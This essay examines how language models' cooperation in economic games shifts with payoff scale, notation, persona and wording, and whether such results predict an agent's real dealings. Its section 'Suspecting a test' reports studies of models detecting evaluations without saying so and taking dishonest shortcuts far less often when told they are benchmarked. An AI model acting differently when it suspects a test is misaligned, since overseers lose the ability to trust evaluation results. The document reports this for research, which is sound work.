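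### Four explanations for the effect of scale

Han and colleagues offer four explanations for their results, and more than one could be right.

One possible explanation is that changing the penalties changes how much the numbers count relative to the text, because the crime story, the persona instruction and the sentence stating the goal stay the same. This fits the finding that persona instructions had different effects at different scales. But the simplest version of this explanation predicts that players told "You are selfish" would be especially uncooperative at sub-unit stakes, where tiny penalties would leave more influence to that line, and those players cooperated more than the "cooperative" ones.

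The explanation still works if the story leads models to take "cooperative" to mean cooperating with the police. The persona would then have the opposite of its intended effect whenever the text influences the model's choice more than the numbers do. Han and colleagues propose removing the story or the persona instruction while keeping the payoffs. If models are reading "cooperative" this way, removing the story alone should end the reversal.

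Another possibility is that models process small numbers differently. Payoffs below 1 are rare in text about rewards, and they break into different tokens from whole numbers. This would fit with most of the change happening at or below λ = 1. But a decimal point can't be the whole cause, because Claude Haiku 4.5 and Gemini reversed their response to the persona between λ = 0.1 and λ = 0.25, and the penalties include decimals at both levels. The nonzero penalties were 0.2, 0.6 and 1 at λ = 0.1, and 0.5, 1.5 and 2.5 at λ = 0.25.

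Han and colleagues tested one format change on Gemini. Writing the penalties with three decimal places instead of two changed cooperation by 0.7 percentage points at λ = 0.1 and by 1.1 points at λ = 1. Raising λ from 0.1 to 1, with three decimal places throughout, changed cooperation by 9.6 points. They suggest testing more formats, such as words and scientific notation.

The companies' training methods may also matter, because each company teaches its models differently to follow instructions and give answers that people prefer. Qwen and Grok cooperated more when told to be selfish at every scale, which suggests the cause is something about those models rather than small numbers. Researchers could test the effect of training by comparing a base model, which has only learned to continue text, with its instruction-trained version. Differences between companies can't explain everything, since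 two Gemini models from Google responded in opposite ways to the persona at sub-unit stakes. Training is also compatible with the other explanations, because it could explain why two models differ without explaining which part of the prompt either one reacts to.

Finally, models may have learned from human writing that large amounts are important. Han and colleagues think any such response must be distorted. They summarize the human experiments as showing modest stake effects that usually run in one direction within a game and appear when the sums are large relative to income. The models' cooperation moved by as much as 64 points, in different directions, and mostly at small scales. This contrast is slightly overstated, because cooperation on *Golden Balls* also changed mostly at the low end of the stakes, and on a Dutch show it rose with the stake. But no human study found a shift close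 to 64 points from changing the units.

Han and colleagues also propose a version that describes each outcome only by its rank, without numbers. This would show how much of the effect depends on the presence of numbers. None of these tests would cost much, since a full set of 2,000 games cost $3.68 with GPT-5.4 Nano and $67 with Grok, the most expensive model.

### The same value in three notations

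One experiment could separate several of these causes. Take the textbook payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0 and turn them into money, with the temptation payoff worth 50 cents. Write these amounts in three ways, then multiply them all by 100:

| | Dollars | Cents | Words |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Small stake** | $0.50, $0.30, $0.10, $0 | 50, 30, 10 and 0 cents | half a dollar, three tenths of a dollar, a tenth of a dollar, nothing |
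| **Hundredfold stake** | $50, $30, $10, $0 | 5,000, 3,000, 1,000 and 0 cents | fifty dollars, thirty dollars, ten dollars, nothing |

A seventh version gives only the rank of each outcome. The story, the labels and the persona instruction stay the same throughout.

Moving along a row changes the notation but not the value, and moving down a column changes the value. The most useful pair is 50 cents and $50, which share the same digits although one is worth a hundred times more. Here are two sets of made-up cooperation rates, in percent:

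| Temptation payoff | If the value matters | If the decimal form matters |
|---|---|---|
| $0.50 | 40 | 40 |
| 50 cents | 41 | 61 |
| Half a dollar | 39 | 60 |
| $50 | 60 | 60 |
| 5,000 cents | 61 | 62 |
| Fifty dollars | 60 | 61 |

A researcher who used only the dollar versions would find the same 20-point rise in both cases and probably call it a stake effect. The other four rows show that in the second case the model was reacting to the text "$0.50" rather than to the amount.

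The explanations predict different results:

| Explanation | Same value, new notation | Hundredfold value, same notation | Ranking only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Text that doesn't scale | Little change | A change that shrinks without the story and persona | Close to the small-stake result, because the text dominates |
| Representation of numbers | $0.50 differs from the other two | A change in dollars, but little in cents or words | Probably close to the whole-number versions |
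| Human response learned from text | Little change | A similar change in all three notations | No amount to react to, so no stake effect |

If training explains the pattern, it should differ between the base model and the instruction-trained version, though this explanation doesn't specify what the pattern would be. Another way to test for a learned human response would be to describe the money as "pocket change" or "a fortune" without giving a figure. If the model associates large sums with importance, those words should shift its choices too.

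The notations aren't perfectly interchangeable. Hardly anyone writes "5,000 cents", so a model might treat it as a trick question. If the model's choices differ only in that version, the odd phrasing is a more likely cause than the value. A fair-minded player may also have good reason to play differently with ranks than with numbers, because a ranking leaves out the size of the gaps between payoffs.

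Notation can matter outside the prisoner's dilemma as well, as one model showed by giving away far more "BTC" than "Bitcoin".

### Recognising a familiar game

Changing the numbers can also make a game easier or harder to recognise. Training data probably contains the payoffs 5, 3, 1 and 0 many times, often next to the textbook solution, and 500, 300, 100 and 0 much less often. If a model defects in the first game because it has memorised that solution, multiplying the payoffs by 100 could change its choice by making the game less familiar, even if the larger stake itself has no effect.

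Leaving out a game's name may not keep a model from recognizing it. Cobben and colleagues told the model that wrote their stories to avoid terms such as "payoff" and "matrix". Claude Sonnet 4.5 still began its reasoning about one story by calling it a "classic coordination game". It then looked for a Schelling point, an option that two players can settle on without talking because it stands out.

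It is hard to say how much such recognition affects play. When Cobben and colleagues added numbers to their stories, equilibrium play in the prisoner's dilemma and Chicken rose by 7.7 points on average, but recognition is only one possible reason. Llama 8B played erratically once its prompt no longer named the prisoner's dilemma, but that doesn't settle the question either.

A cleaner test would disguise the payoffs without changing the game. Multiplying 5, 3, 1 and 0 by 7 and adding 2 gives 37, 23, 9 and 2. The best replies are the same, and so is the cooperation index:

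(23 − 9) / (37 − 2) = 14/35 = 0.4

The researcher would then multiply both the familiar and the disguised payoffs by 100. If the model's choices change only with the familiar payoffs, recognition is the likely cause. If they change about equally with both, recognition of the textbook numbers is not needed to explain the effect. It would also help to ask the model, in a separate prompt, to name the game.

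### Suspecting a test

Recognising a game is different from suspecting that someone is running a test, although one may lead to the other. Suspicion could vary with the stake. An offer of $100,000 to share with a stranger is less believable than an offer of $10, so a model might treat only the larger offer as an experiment.

Cobben and colleagues checked whether models recognised the study's stories as tests and changed their behaviour to pass. They had another model read 2,666 pieces of written reasoning from ten models, and it flagged nine, or 0.34 percent. Seven of the nine came from the prisoner's dilemma, where the rate was 1.4 percent.

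This figure could be too low for several reasons. It excludes cases where a model noticed the test but didn't obviously act on it. For five of the ten models, Cobben and colleagues had only summaries of the reasoning, which may leave out a passing remark about a test. A model can also detect a test without writing anything about it. *Evaluation Awareness*, by the AI policy think tank IAPS, cites tests of Claude Opus 4.6 by the UK AI Security Institute. The model correctly identified evaluations 80 percent of the time but disclosed that awareness in only 2.3 percent of interactions. For its predecessor, the figures were 72 and 11 percent. A count based on written reasoning could therefore have suggested that awareness was declining when detection had actually risen.

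The 0.34 percent also comes from models that have since been superseded. None of the 321 pieces of reasoning from DeepSeek V3.2 was flagged. *Like US models, Chinese AI is learning to 'game' safety tests* (Chow, 2026) reports that by June 2026 DeepSeek V4 Pro had written in its reasoning that a scenario was probably fictional, and that Chinese models had gone from almost no awareness of tests to nearly the level of American ones within a few months. *Chinese AI models are learning to detect safety tests* (Constantin, 2026) attributes the finding to Neo Research and names Kimi K2.6 as another model that can tell when it is being evaluated.

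Some developers now check a model's internal activity, as well as its writing, for signs that it suspects a test. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) describes how Anthropic did this for Claude Mythos 5.2. An investigator examined the model's internal activity during audits, and a judge scored how clearly that activity linked awareness of a test to a choice the model made. The link was clear enough to count in 43 percent of transcripts, compared with 32 to 36 percent for three earlier models. But cheema points out that Anthropic does little to estimate how the awareness changed the model's behaviour, or even in which direction.

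A model might suspect a test and still choose as it would have otherwise, so what matters for a game experiment is whether the suspicion changes the model's choice. *Metagaming matters for training, evaluation, and oversight* (Schoen and Nitishinskaya, 2026) reports that awareness of evaluation has already influenced the results of some alignment tests.

A direct way to measure the effect of recognition is to tell the model that it is being tested. In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, peralice (2026) took a task that tempts models to cheat and added a line saying the task was part of "a benchmark that measures agent behaviour". Claude Fable 5.2 took the dishonest shortcut in 34 percent of runs without the line and 7 percent with it. Fable 5.1's rate fell only from 57 to 53 percent. This was a few days' work on a single task, and peralice calls it very tentative.

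In *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness*, Hsu and Arnesen (2026) studied agents that run into warnings or restrictions during long tasks. Telling the agents that they were in an evaluation made no significant difference, but telling them what it was testing changed their success rates substantially, with correct and incorrect descriptions having opposite effects. This may help explain the drop for Fable 5.2, since peralice's line mentioned both that the task was a benchmark and what the benchmark measured.

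If the same is true of economic games, the model's guess about the purpose of the test could matter more than its suspicion that it is being tested. A dictator that guesses the researcher is measuring kindness has a reason to give more, while one that guesses the subject is game theory has a reason to keep everything, and a larger sum could change the guess. Researchers could check by running each amount with no stated purpose, with fairness as the stated purpose, and with skill at maximising payoffs as the stated purpose. If the stake effect disappears whenever the purpose is stated, the amount probably affected choices by changing the model's guess. However, stating a purpose also acts as an instruction, and it might push gifts so close to nothing or half that the stake can no longer affect them.

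### When the results show no difference

Experiments like these often find no clear difference, but a large effect may still exist. Averaging results across models can hide it, because opposite effects in different models cancel out.

In Han and colleagues' experiment, the part of the scale effect that all five models shared accounted for 5.8 percent of the variation in cooperation across combinations of model, language and scale. The part that differed between models accounted for 17.9 percent. Without Grok, the shared part was no longer statistically significant, although each of the other four models still responded to scale. Researchers should therefore estimate the effect for each model before averaging across models.

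Another reason is that a test can be too weak to detect a difference. When Ye and colleagues reworded their prisoner's dilemma, the largest shift for Gemini 2.5 Flash was 9.0 points, which was not significant, while the largest for Claude Haiku 4.5 was a significant 3.3 points. Changing how the prompt presented earlier rounds moved Gemini's cooperation by as much as 13.8 points, which was also not significant. Gemini's larger shifts missed significance because its results varied more from run to run. Treating them as "no effect" would wrongly suggest that Gemini was the more stable model.

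To show that a change makes little difference, researchers can use an equivalence test. They first choose a margin *m*, the largest difference they would be willing to ignore. If *d* is the measured difference and SE its standard error, they then check that

(*d* + *m*) / SE > 1.645 and (*m* − *d*) / SE > 1.645

The first condition rules out a difference below −*m*, and the second rules out one above *m*, each at the 5 percent level. Checking both is equivalent to checking that the 90 percent confidence interval for the difference lies entirely between −*m* and *m*.

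Suppose a model cooperates in 60 percent of decisions at $1 and 58 percent at $100, and the margin is 5 points. The conclusion depends on how many independent decisions those rates come from:

| Decisions at each stake | p-value for a difference | 90% interval for the drop (points) | Conclusion |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.77 | −9.4 to 13.4 | No significant difference, but equivalence not shown |
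| 2,000 | 0.20 | −0.6 to 4.6 | Equivalent within 5 points |
| 10,000 | 0.004 | 0.9 to 3.1 | A real difference, but equivalent within 5 points |

With 100 decisions, the rate could have changed by anywhere from a 13-point drop to a 9-point rise, so the experiment provides little evidence about the stake's effect. With 10,000 decisions, the stake clearly has an effect, but it is small enough to ignore by the chosen standard. Decisions within a ten-round game aren't independent, so an experiment with repeated play would need more decisions.

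Researchers should set the margin before they see the data, based on how the result will be used. A very small margin may be impractical, since one of Gemini's rates moved by 3.8 points when Han and colleagues repeated part of their experiment.

Han and colleagues' comparison of two and three decimal places gave p-values of 0.84 at λ = 0.1 and 0.68 at λ = 1, but high p-values don't show that the format has no effect. If they come from ordinary two-sided tests, they imply standard errors of about 3.6 and 2.7 points. The 90 percent intervals would run from about −5.2 to 6.7 points at λ = 0.1 and from about −3.3 to 5.5 at λ = 1. Neither fits within a 5-point margin, and an effect of 5 or 6 points would be more than half the size of the 9.6-point change they found between the two scales. Han and colleagues rightly say that this small check doesn't prove notation irrelevant.

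## Does cooperation in a small game predict conduct when more is at stake?

Suppose a company wants an AI agent to settle disputes with its suppliers. It reads that a model cooperates in 75 percent of prisoner's dilemmas with payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0, and concludes that the model will deal fairly over a $50,000 invoice. The conclusion rests on three premises:

1. The small game measures a general tendency to cooperate.
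2. The tendency stays the same when the amounts grow.
3. It also stays the same when the wording changes.

The company could mean several things by "predict". It might expect the same 75 percent cooperation rate in invoice disputes. It might expect only the ranking of models to stay the same, which would be enough for choosing between them. Or it might know how cooperation usually changes with the stake and adjust the 75 percent to account for that. If every model's rate fell by half between the game and the invoice disputes, a prediction of 75 percent would be badly wrong, but the ranking would not change, and anyone who knew about the halving could predict the new rates exactly.

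### Is there a general tendency to measure?

Some evidence suggests that it does. In Affonso's experiment with 25 models, cooperation and trust followed a similar pattern across models, and GPT-5 Nano came last on both. The four larger Claude models cooperated at almost the same rate, between 69 and 71.5 percent.

But models that cooperated more did not demand less when they bargained over a sum. In games between models, demands ranged from 32 to 51 percent of the total. The bargaining game may be more relevant than the cooperation game for an agent that negotiates with suppliers.

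An overall rate can also hide why a model cooperates. Gemini 3 Pro cooperated 56 percent of the time in Affonso's ten-round games. Its rate started at 87 percent and stayed above 54 percent through round nine, then dropped to zero in round ten, when the other player could no longer retaliate. Claude Opus 4.6 still cooperated 57 percent of the time in the last round. The two models' overall rates differ by about 15 points, but the gap was 57 points in the last round, which is more like a dispute with a supplier the company will never use again.

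Llama 3.3 70B's choices and advice varied widely with the set-up. In *The Memory Curse* (2026), where models played the prisoner's dilemma without reasoning first, it cooperated every time. In Affonso's repeated games, it cooperated 14 percent of the time after the other player had cooperated and 22 percent after a defection. When Cobben and colleagues asked it for advice, it told both players to cooperate in 84 percent of stories but only 8 percent of games presented as payoffs alone. It's hard to say which of these figures, if any, reflects the model's general tendency.

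### Predicting cooperation at other scales

Han and colleagues' experiment with ten payoff scales is the best test of whether cooperation stays the same as the amounts grow. The table shows the error, in percentage points, if a researcher had measured the five main models only at λ = 1, the original penalties, and used those rates to predict the rates at every other scale. The last column shows how many of the ten pairs of models kept the order they had at λ = 1. Random guessing would get five right on average.

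| Scale | Average error | Largest error | Pairs in the same order |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 15.9 | 53.5 (Grok) | 4 of 10 |
| 0.1 | 12.7 | 36.9 (Grok) | 6 of 10 |
| 0.25 | 5.8 | 9.8 (Gemini) | 8 of 10 |
| 0.5 | 5.4 | 17.9 (Grok) | 8 of 10 |
| 2 | 4.9 | 10.1 (Grok) | 10 of 10 |
| 5 | 5.2 | 10.4 (GPT) | 10 of 10 |
| 10 | 3.4 | 6.8 (Grok) | 10 of 10 |
| 100 | 6.9 | 15.5 (Grok) | 8 of 10 |
| 1,000 | 5.6 | 9.2 (Gemini) | 9 of 10 |

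Cooperation at small stakes predicts cooperation at larger stakes fairly well. Of the 25 predictions for scales above 1, 22 are within 10 points, and chance alone would produce errors of about 2 points. The five models rank in the same order at λ = 1, 2, 5 and 10. At 1,000, the only change is that Claude and Qwen, which are one point apart, swap places.

The rates at λ = 0.01 and λ = 0.1 match much less well, mainly because of Grok. Grok has the lowest rate of any model at λ = 0.01 (27.4 percent) and the highest at λ = 2 (91.0 percent). Its 95 percent confidence intervals don't overlap with any other model's at either scale, so chance is unlikely to explain these rankings.

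For these five models and this prompt, it would have been reasonable to measure a model at λ = 1 and ignore the smallest scales, because the company's invoice is in large numbers. But prices for small online services are often fractions of a dollar, and an agent that buys them would encounter the scales where Grok's rank changes most.

The persona instruction affected the ranking more than a thousandfold increase in the penalties did. Among players told to be cooperative, the five models rank in the same order at λ = 1 and λ = 1,000. Among those told to be selfish, only GPT and Gemini swap places. But at λ = 1, Qwen ranks last when told to be cooperative, at about 7 percent, and second when told to be selfish, at 77 percent. A ranking is therefore of little use to the company unless the benchmark gave the models instructions like the company's.

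### Predicting from bare payoffs to stories

Most benchmarks differ from the company's situation in wording as well as amounts, and even small changes in wording can affect cooperation. Kundu and colleagues found that some models cooperated significantly less when the prompt described how the players differed instead of what they had in common.

Cobben and colleagues' results allow a comparison across a much larger change, from payoffs alone to a full story about the same type of game. With payoffs alone, 12 of the 14 models, all but GPT-4o and Llama 3.3 70B, almost never advised both players to cooperate in the prisoner's dilemma. In stories, the rate of advising both to cooperate ranged from 2 to 98 percent across the same 14 models.

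With payoffs alone, 12 of the 14 models scored about zero for cooperation, so the bare game doesn't rank the models in 66 of the 91 possible pairs. In 22 of the other 25 pairs, the model that cooperated more with bare payoffs also cooperated more in stories. This result depends on just two models, because all 25 pairs include GPT-4o or Llama 3.3 70B. Claude 4.5 Opus accounts for two of the three exceptions, because it was the most cooperative model in stories and tied for last without them.

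When nearly every model defects, the game doesn't separate them. The 12 models all gave the same answer, though some may have been much closer to cooperating than others. A researcher could lower the temptation payoff in steps and rank the models by the point at which each one starts to cooperate. With payoffs of 3.2, 3, 1 and 0, for example, defecting against a cooperator gains only 0.2 points instead of 2, although defection still dominates.

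Near-uniform cooperation causes the same problem. In *The Memory Curse*, four models all cooperated at least 99 percent of the time when they had a history of one round. With 80 rounds, three of them still cooperated every time, but GPT-OSS-20B, an open model from OpenAI, fell to 25 percent. A test with a short history would not have shown this difference, and an agent that deals with the same supplier for months will have a long history.

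Affonso's games don't have this problem, because cooperation rates varied widely even though the actions had neutral labels. Cobben and colleagues also tested seven of the same models on their stories. For all but Llama 3.3 70B, the table shows how often the model cooperated in the repeated games and how often it advised both players to cooperate in the stories, in percent.

| Model | Repeated games, neutral labels | Stories, one decision |
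|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 69 to 72 | 98 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 69 to 72 | 75 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 57 | 18 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 56 | 9 |
| GPT-5 Mini | 6 | 66 |
| GPT-5 Nano | 2 | 49 |

Of these six models, the two Claude models rank highest in both the repeated games and the stories, but the Gemini and GPT models switch places in the ranking. For example, Gemini 3 Pro cooperated more than GPT-5 Nano in the repeated games but far less in the stories.

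Gemini's low scores in the stories are consistent with its final-round play. Each story involves a single decision, and Gemini 3 Pro also stopped cooperating when no further round would follow. But that explanation doesn't fit GPT-5 Nano, which cooperated less than 3 percent of the time in every round of the repeated games. The two experiments also differ in more than wording. For example, some of Affonso's models played each other, while the rest played only fixed programs.

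### Predicting a pattern of change

If cooperation changed in a regular way with the stake or the story, the company could correct for it. Cobben and colleagues found that removing the story lowered joint cooperation in the prisoner's dilemma for all 14 models, usually to about zero. Anyone who knows a model's cooperation rate with a story can therefore make a good guess about its rate with payoffs alone.

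The company needs to predict in the other direction, from a bare game to a case with people, contracts and consequences. A cooperation rate of zero in the bare game doesn't reliably predict the rate in such a case. Grok 4.1 Fast and Claude 4.5 Opus both had a rate of zero when given only the payoffs, but in stories Grok cooperated 2 percent of the time and Claude 98 percent.

Cooperation rates at two payoff scales can also fail to predict the rate at a scale between them. In Han and colleagues' experiment, Grok cooperated 88 percent of the time at λ = 10, 65 percent at λ = 100 and 87 percent at λ = 1,000. The dip at λ = 100 appeared in all five languages. Most of it came from players told to be cooperative, whose rate fell from 77 to 40 percent and then rose to 75 percent.

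Measuring a model's choices at a lower and a higher stake isn't always enough to predict its choices at stakes in between. Predicting beyond the largest stake tested is even riskier. A researcher who believes there is a pattern should fit it to some of the stakes and check it on the rest.

### Models that hardly change

The best evidence that conduct carries over to higher stakes comes from the dictator game. Einwiller and colleagues found that DeepSeek-V3 and Claude 3 Haiku stayed close to an even split across eight amounts and eight units, including litres of water and kilograms of rice, so their split at $10 predicted their split at other amounts well. Results from the prisoner's dilemma also suggest some stability, since Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite cooperated more than GPT, Claude and Qwen at all ten of Han and colleagues' scales.

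This is evidence that a tendency can persist at larger amounts, but it applies to particular models in particular games. In the same dictator test, Gemini 2.0 Flash gave away a larger share as the sum grew. A steady split in one game also doesn't guarantee steady behaviour in another. On Buyl and colleagues' trust and investment prompts, DeepSeek-V3's average score fell at the middle budget and then recovered.

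Another argument for transfer is that models usually make the same choice when given the same prompt again. Cobben and colleagues ran 278 of their scenarios five times with each of 13 models. On average, 92 percent of the results matched the most common result for that scenario. Five coin tosses would average about 69 percent on this measure, because at least three always match, so the models were not choosing at random.

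A model's choices in one game can predict its choices in another only if they are consistent when the same prompt is repeated, but that consistency isn't enough. Claude 4.5 Opus was the most consistent of the 13 models, at 96 percent, yet its cooperation also changed the most when the story was removed from the prompt, falling from 98 percent to zero.

A simple calculation shows why more runs don't help. Suppose a model's cooperation rate differs from prompt to prompt with a standard deviation of 20 points, and single decisions under one prompt vary with a standard deviation of 50 points (as they do when the rate is near one half). If a researcher uses *k* prompts and runs each one *n* times, the standard error of the estimated average rate across prompts is

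√(20²/*k* + 50²/(*kn*))

| Prompts | Runs of each | Total decisions | Standard error (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100 | 100 | 20.6 |
| 1 | 10,000 | 10,000 | 20.0 |
| 10 | 10 | 100 | 8.1 |
| 50 | 2 | 100 | 5.7 |

Ten thousand runs of one prompt are hardly better than a hundred, because they only measure that prompt more precisely. Spreading a hundred decisions over 50 prompts instead of one cuts the error by almost three quarters. Even then, the estimate applies only to prompts like those 50, so a set of abstract games wouldn't cover invoice disputes.

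### The same debate about people

Economists have long argued about the external validity of these games, meaning whether the results hold outside the laboratory. Levitt and List (2007) argued in *What Do Laboratory Experiments Measuring Social Preferences Reveal About the Real World?* that choices in a laboratory game depend not only on how much a person cares about others, but also on the stakes, the context, who chose to take part and how closely others are watching. If any of these change outside the laboratory, the person may behave differently there even if they care about others just as much.

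*On the External Validity of Social Preference Games* (Galizzi and Navarro-Martinez, 2019) compared people's choices in several games with their behaviour in the field and with what they reported having done in the past. The game choices explained both poorly. The experiments are still useful, because a game can show that people on average respond to a change in the rules even if it can't predict which of them will help a stranger.

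Some of these concerns apply directly to language models. A model may behave differently if the situation looks like a test, as a person may when an experimenter is watching. Levitt and List's points about stakes and context correspond to the company's assumptions about amounts and wording. However, models don't volunteer for experiments, so self-selection isn't a concern, and the company can deploy exactly the version that the researcher tested.

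When a person's choices in a game only weakly predict their later behaviour, this may be partly because the measurement is noisy, since people usually play a game once or a few times. But a researcher can ask a language model the same question thousands of times, so if its choices in the game still don't match its choices elsewhere, noise is unlikely to be the main reason.

Models are also much easier to test in the field than people, because following people out of the laboratory takes time and money. The company could give the model a hundred old invoice disputes with the names replaced and see what it does with each one, which would be a more direct test than any of the four games.

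### From games to teams of agents

In *Cooperative Profiles Predict Multi-Agent LLM Team Performance in AI for Science Workflows*, Kumar, Bharathwaj and Jurgens (2026) tested whether models' play in economic games predicts how well they do in an agent task. (This is a different Kumar from the one whose team trained Qwen on invented documents.) They had 41 open models play six group games, then organised copies of each model into teams that analysed data and wrote a scientific report. The agents could run code and send messages, and all the teams shared one budget of $0.50 to $10. The paper covers 17,388 such runs.

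The detailed results are more mixed than the paper's conclusion that cooperative behaviour in the games robustly predicts better reports. The table shows the estimated change in each score, on a scale of 0 to 100, when a model is one standard deviation higher on one game measure and the others are held constant.

| Measure from the game | Accuracy | Quality | Completeness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Effort in a game where the lowest effort sets everyone's reward | +1.9 | −3.9 | −9.6 |
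| Contributions to avoid a shared loss | +0.2 | +1.3 | −2.3 |
| Withdrawals from a pool to build the team's product | −2.3 | −16.2 | −23.2 |
| Amount taken from a common resource | −6.5 | +65.1 | +4.3 (not clearly different from zero) |
| Amount taken when players can punish each other | +2.0 | −52.0 | +31.1 |
| Contributions to the group in a public goods game | −5.2 | +15.1 | −26.8 |

The public goods game is the closest of the six to the prisoner's dilemma, because each player does best by keeping the money while the group does best if everyone contributes. Models that contributed more to their group wrote reports that scored higher on quality but lower on accuracy and completeness.

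The results for taking from a common resource also don't clearly show that more cooperative models perform better. A model one standard deviation greedier in both versions of that game would score about 13 points higher on quality and 35 points higher on completeness, but 4.5 points lower on accuracy. The two versions have large, opposite effects on quality (65.1 and −52.0), which often happens when two measures are closely related and a statistical model tries to separate them.

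Withdrawals are the only measure with a sizeable effect in the same direction on all three scores. Kumar and colleagues interpret low withdrawals as saving resources for others. But in this game, the points a player withdraws are subtracted from that player's payoff and used to improve the team's product, and everyone gets 20 points if both teams' products are good enough. If all ten players withdraw 6 points, both teams succeed and each player finishes with 14. If they all withdraw 5, both teams fail and each player loses 5. Withdrawing less therefore helps the group only when withdrawals are above 6. Below that, it looks more like free-riding, so the negative effects don't clearly show that cooperative models write better reports.

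The evidence is also more limited than the number of runs suggests. Each model has only one score per game, so the analysis compares just 41 models, and it uses 11 characteristics of each to explain the results. The published equation has no separate term for each model, so it treats about 85 sets of conditions per model as independent evidence, which probably makes the estimates look more precise than they are. A stronger test would be to predict the report scores of models left out of the analysis.

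Kumar and colleagues sometimes told the agents to think about what the others were likely to believe and do, so the effect of this instruction can be measured without comparing different models. In the games, the instruction moved play slightly closer to the best outcome for the group. This benefit carried over only in part to the science task, where the instruction raised completeness by 2.3 points but had no detectable effect on accuracy or quality.

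Developers would like games to work as a screening test because they are quick to run. In the study, playing all six games once took a median of 1.5 minutes, compared with 10.4 minutes for one run of the science task. But the study doesn't test whether the games predict equally well when more is at stake, because its main analysis only adjusts for the average effect of the budget. Its agents also shared a goal and had no private payoff from letting the others down. The company's agent would have one, because every dollar it withholds from a supplier saves its client a dollar.

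### When the partner or the model changes

Even if a model makes the same choices when more is at stake, the outcome may be different. Cobben and colleagues' main scores come from pairing each model with itself. When they combined the answers of different models instead, joint cooperation in the prisoner's dilemma fell by an average of 13 points, and by 44 points for Claude 4.5 Opus, although no model had changed its advice. Claude 4.5 Opus still almost always recommended cooperation, but many of its new partners didn't.

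The company may also replace the model. In Affonso's games, GPT-4o Mini cooperated 50 percent of the time and GPT-5 Mini 6 percent, while cooperation by Google's Flash models rose from 8 percent for Gemini 2.0 to 57 percent for Gemini 3. An upgrade could change the agent's behaviour more than any increase in invoice size, so the company would have to repeat its tests.
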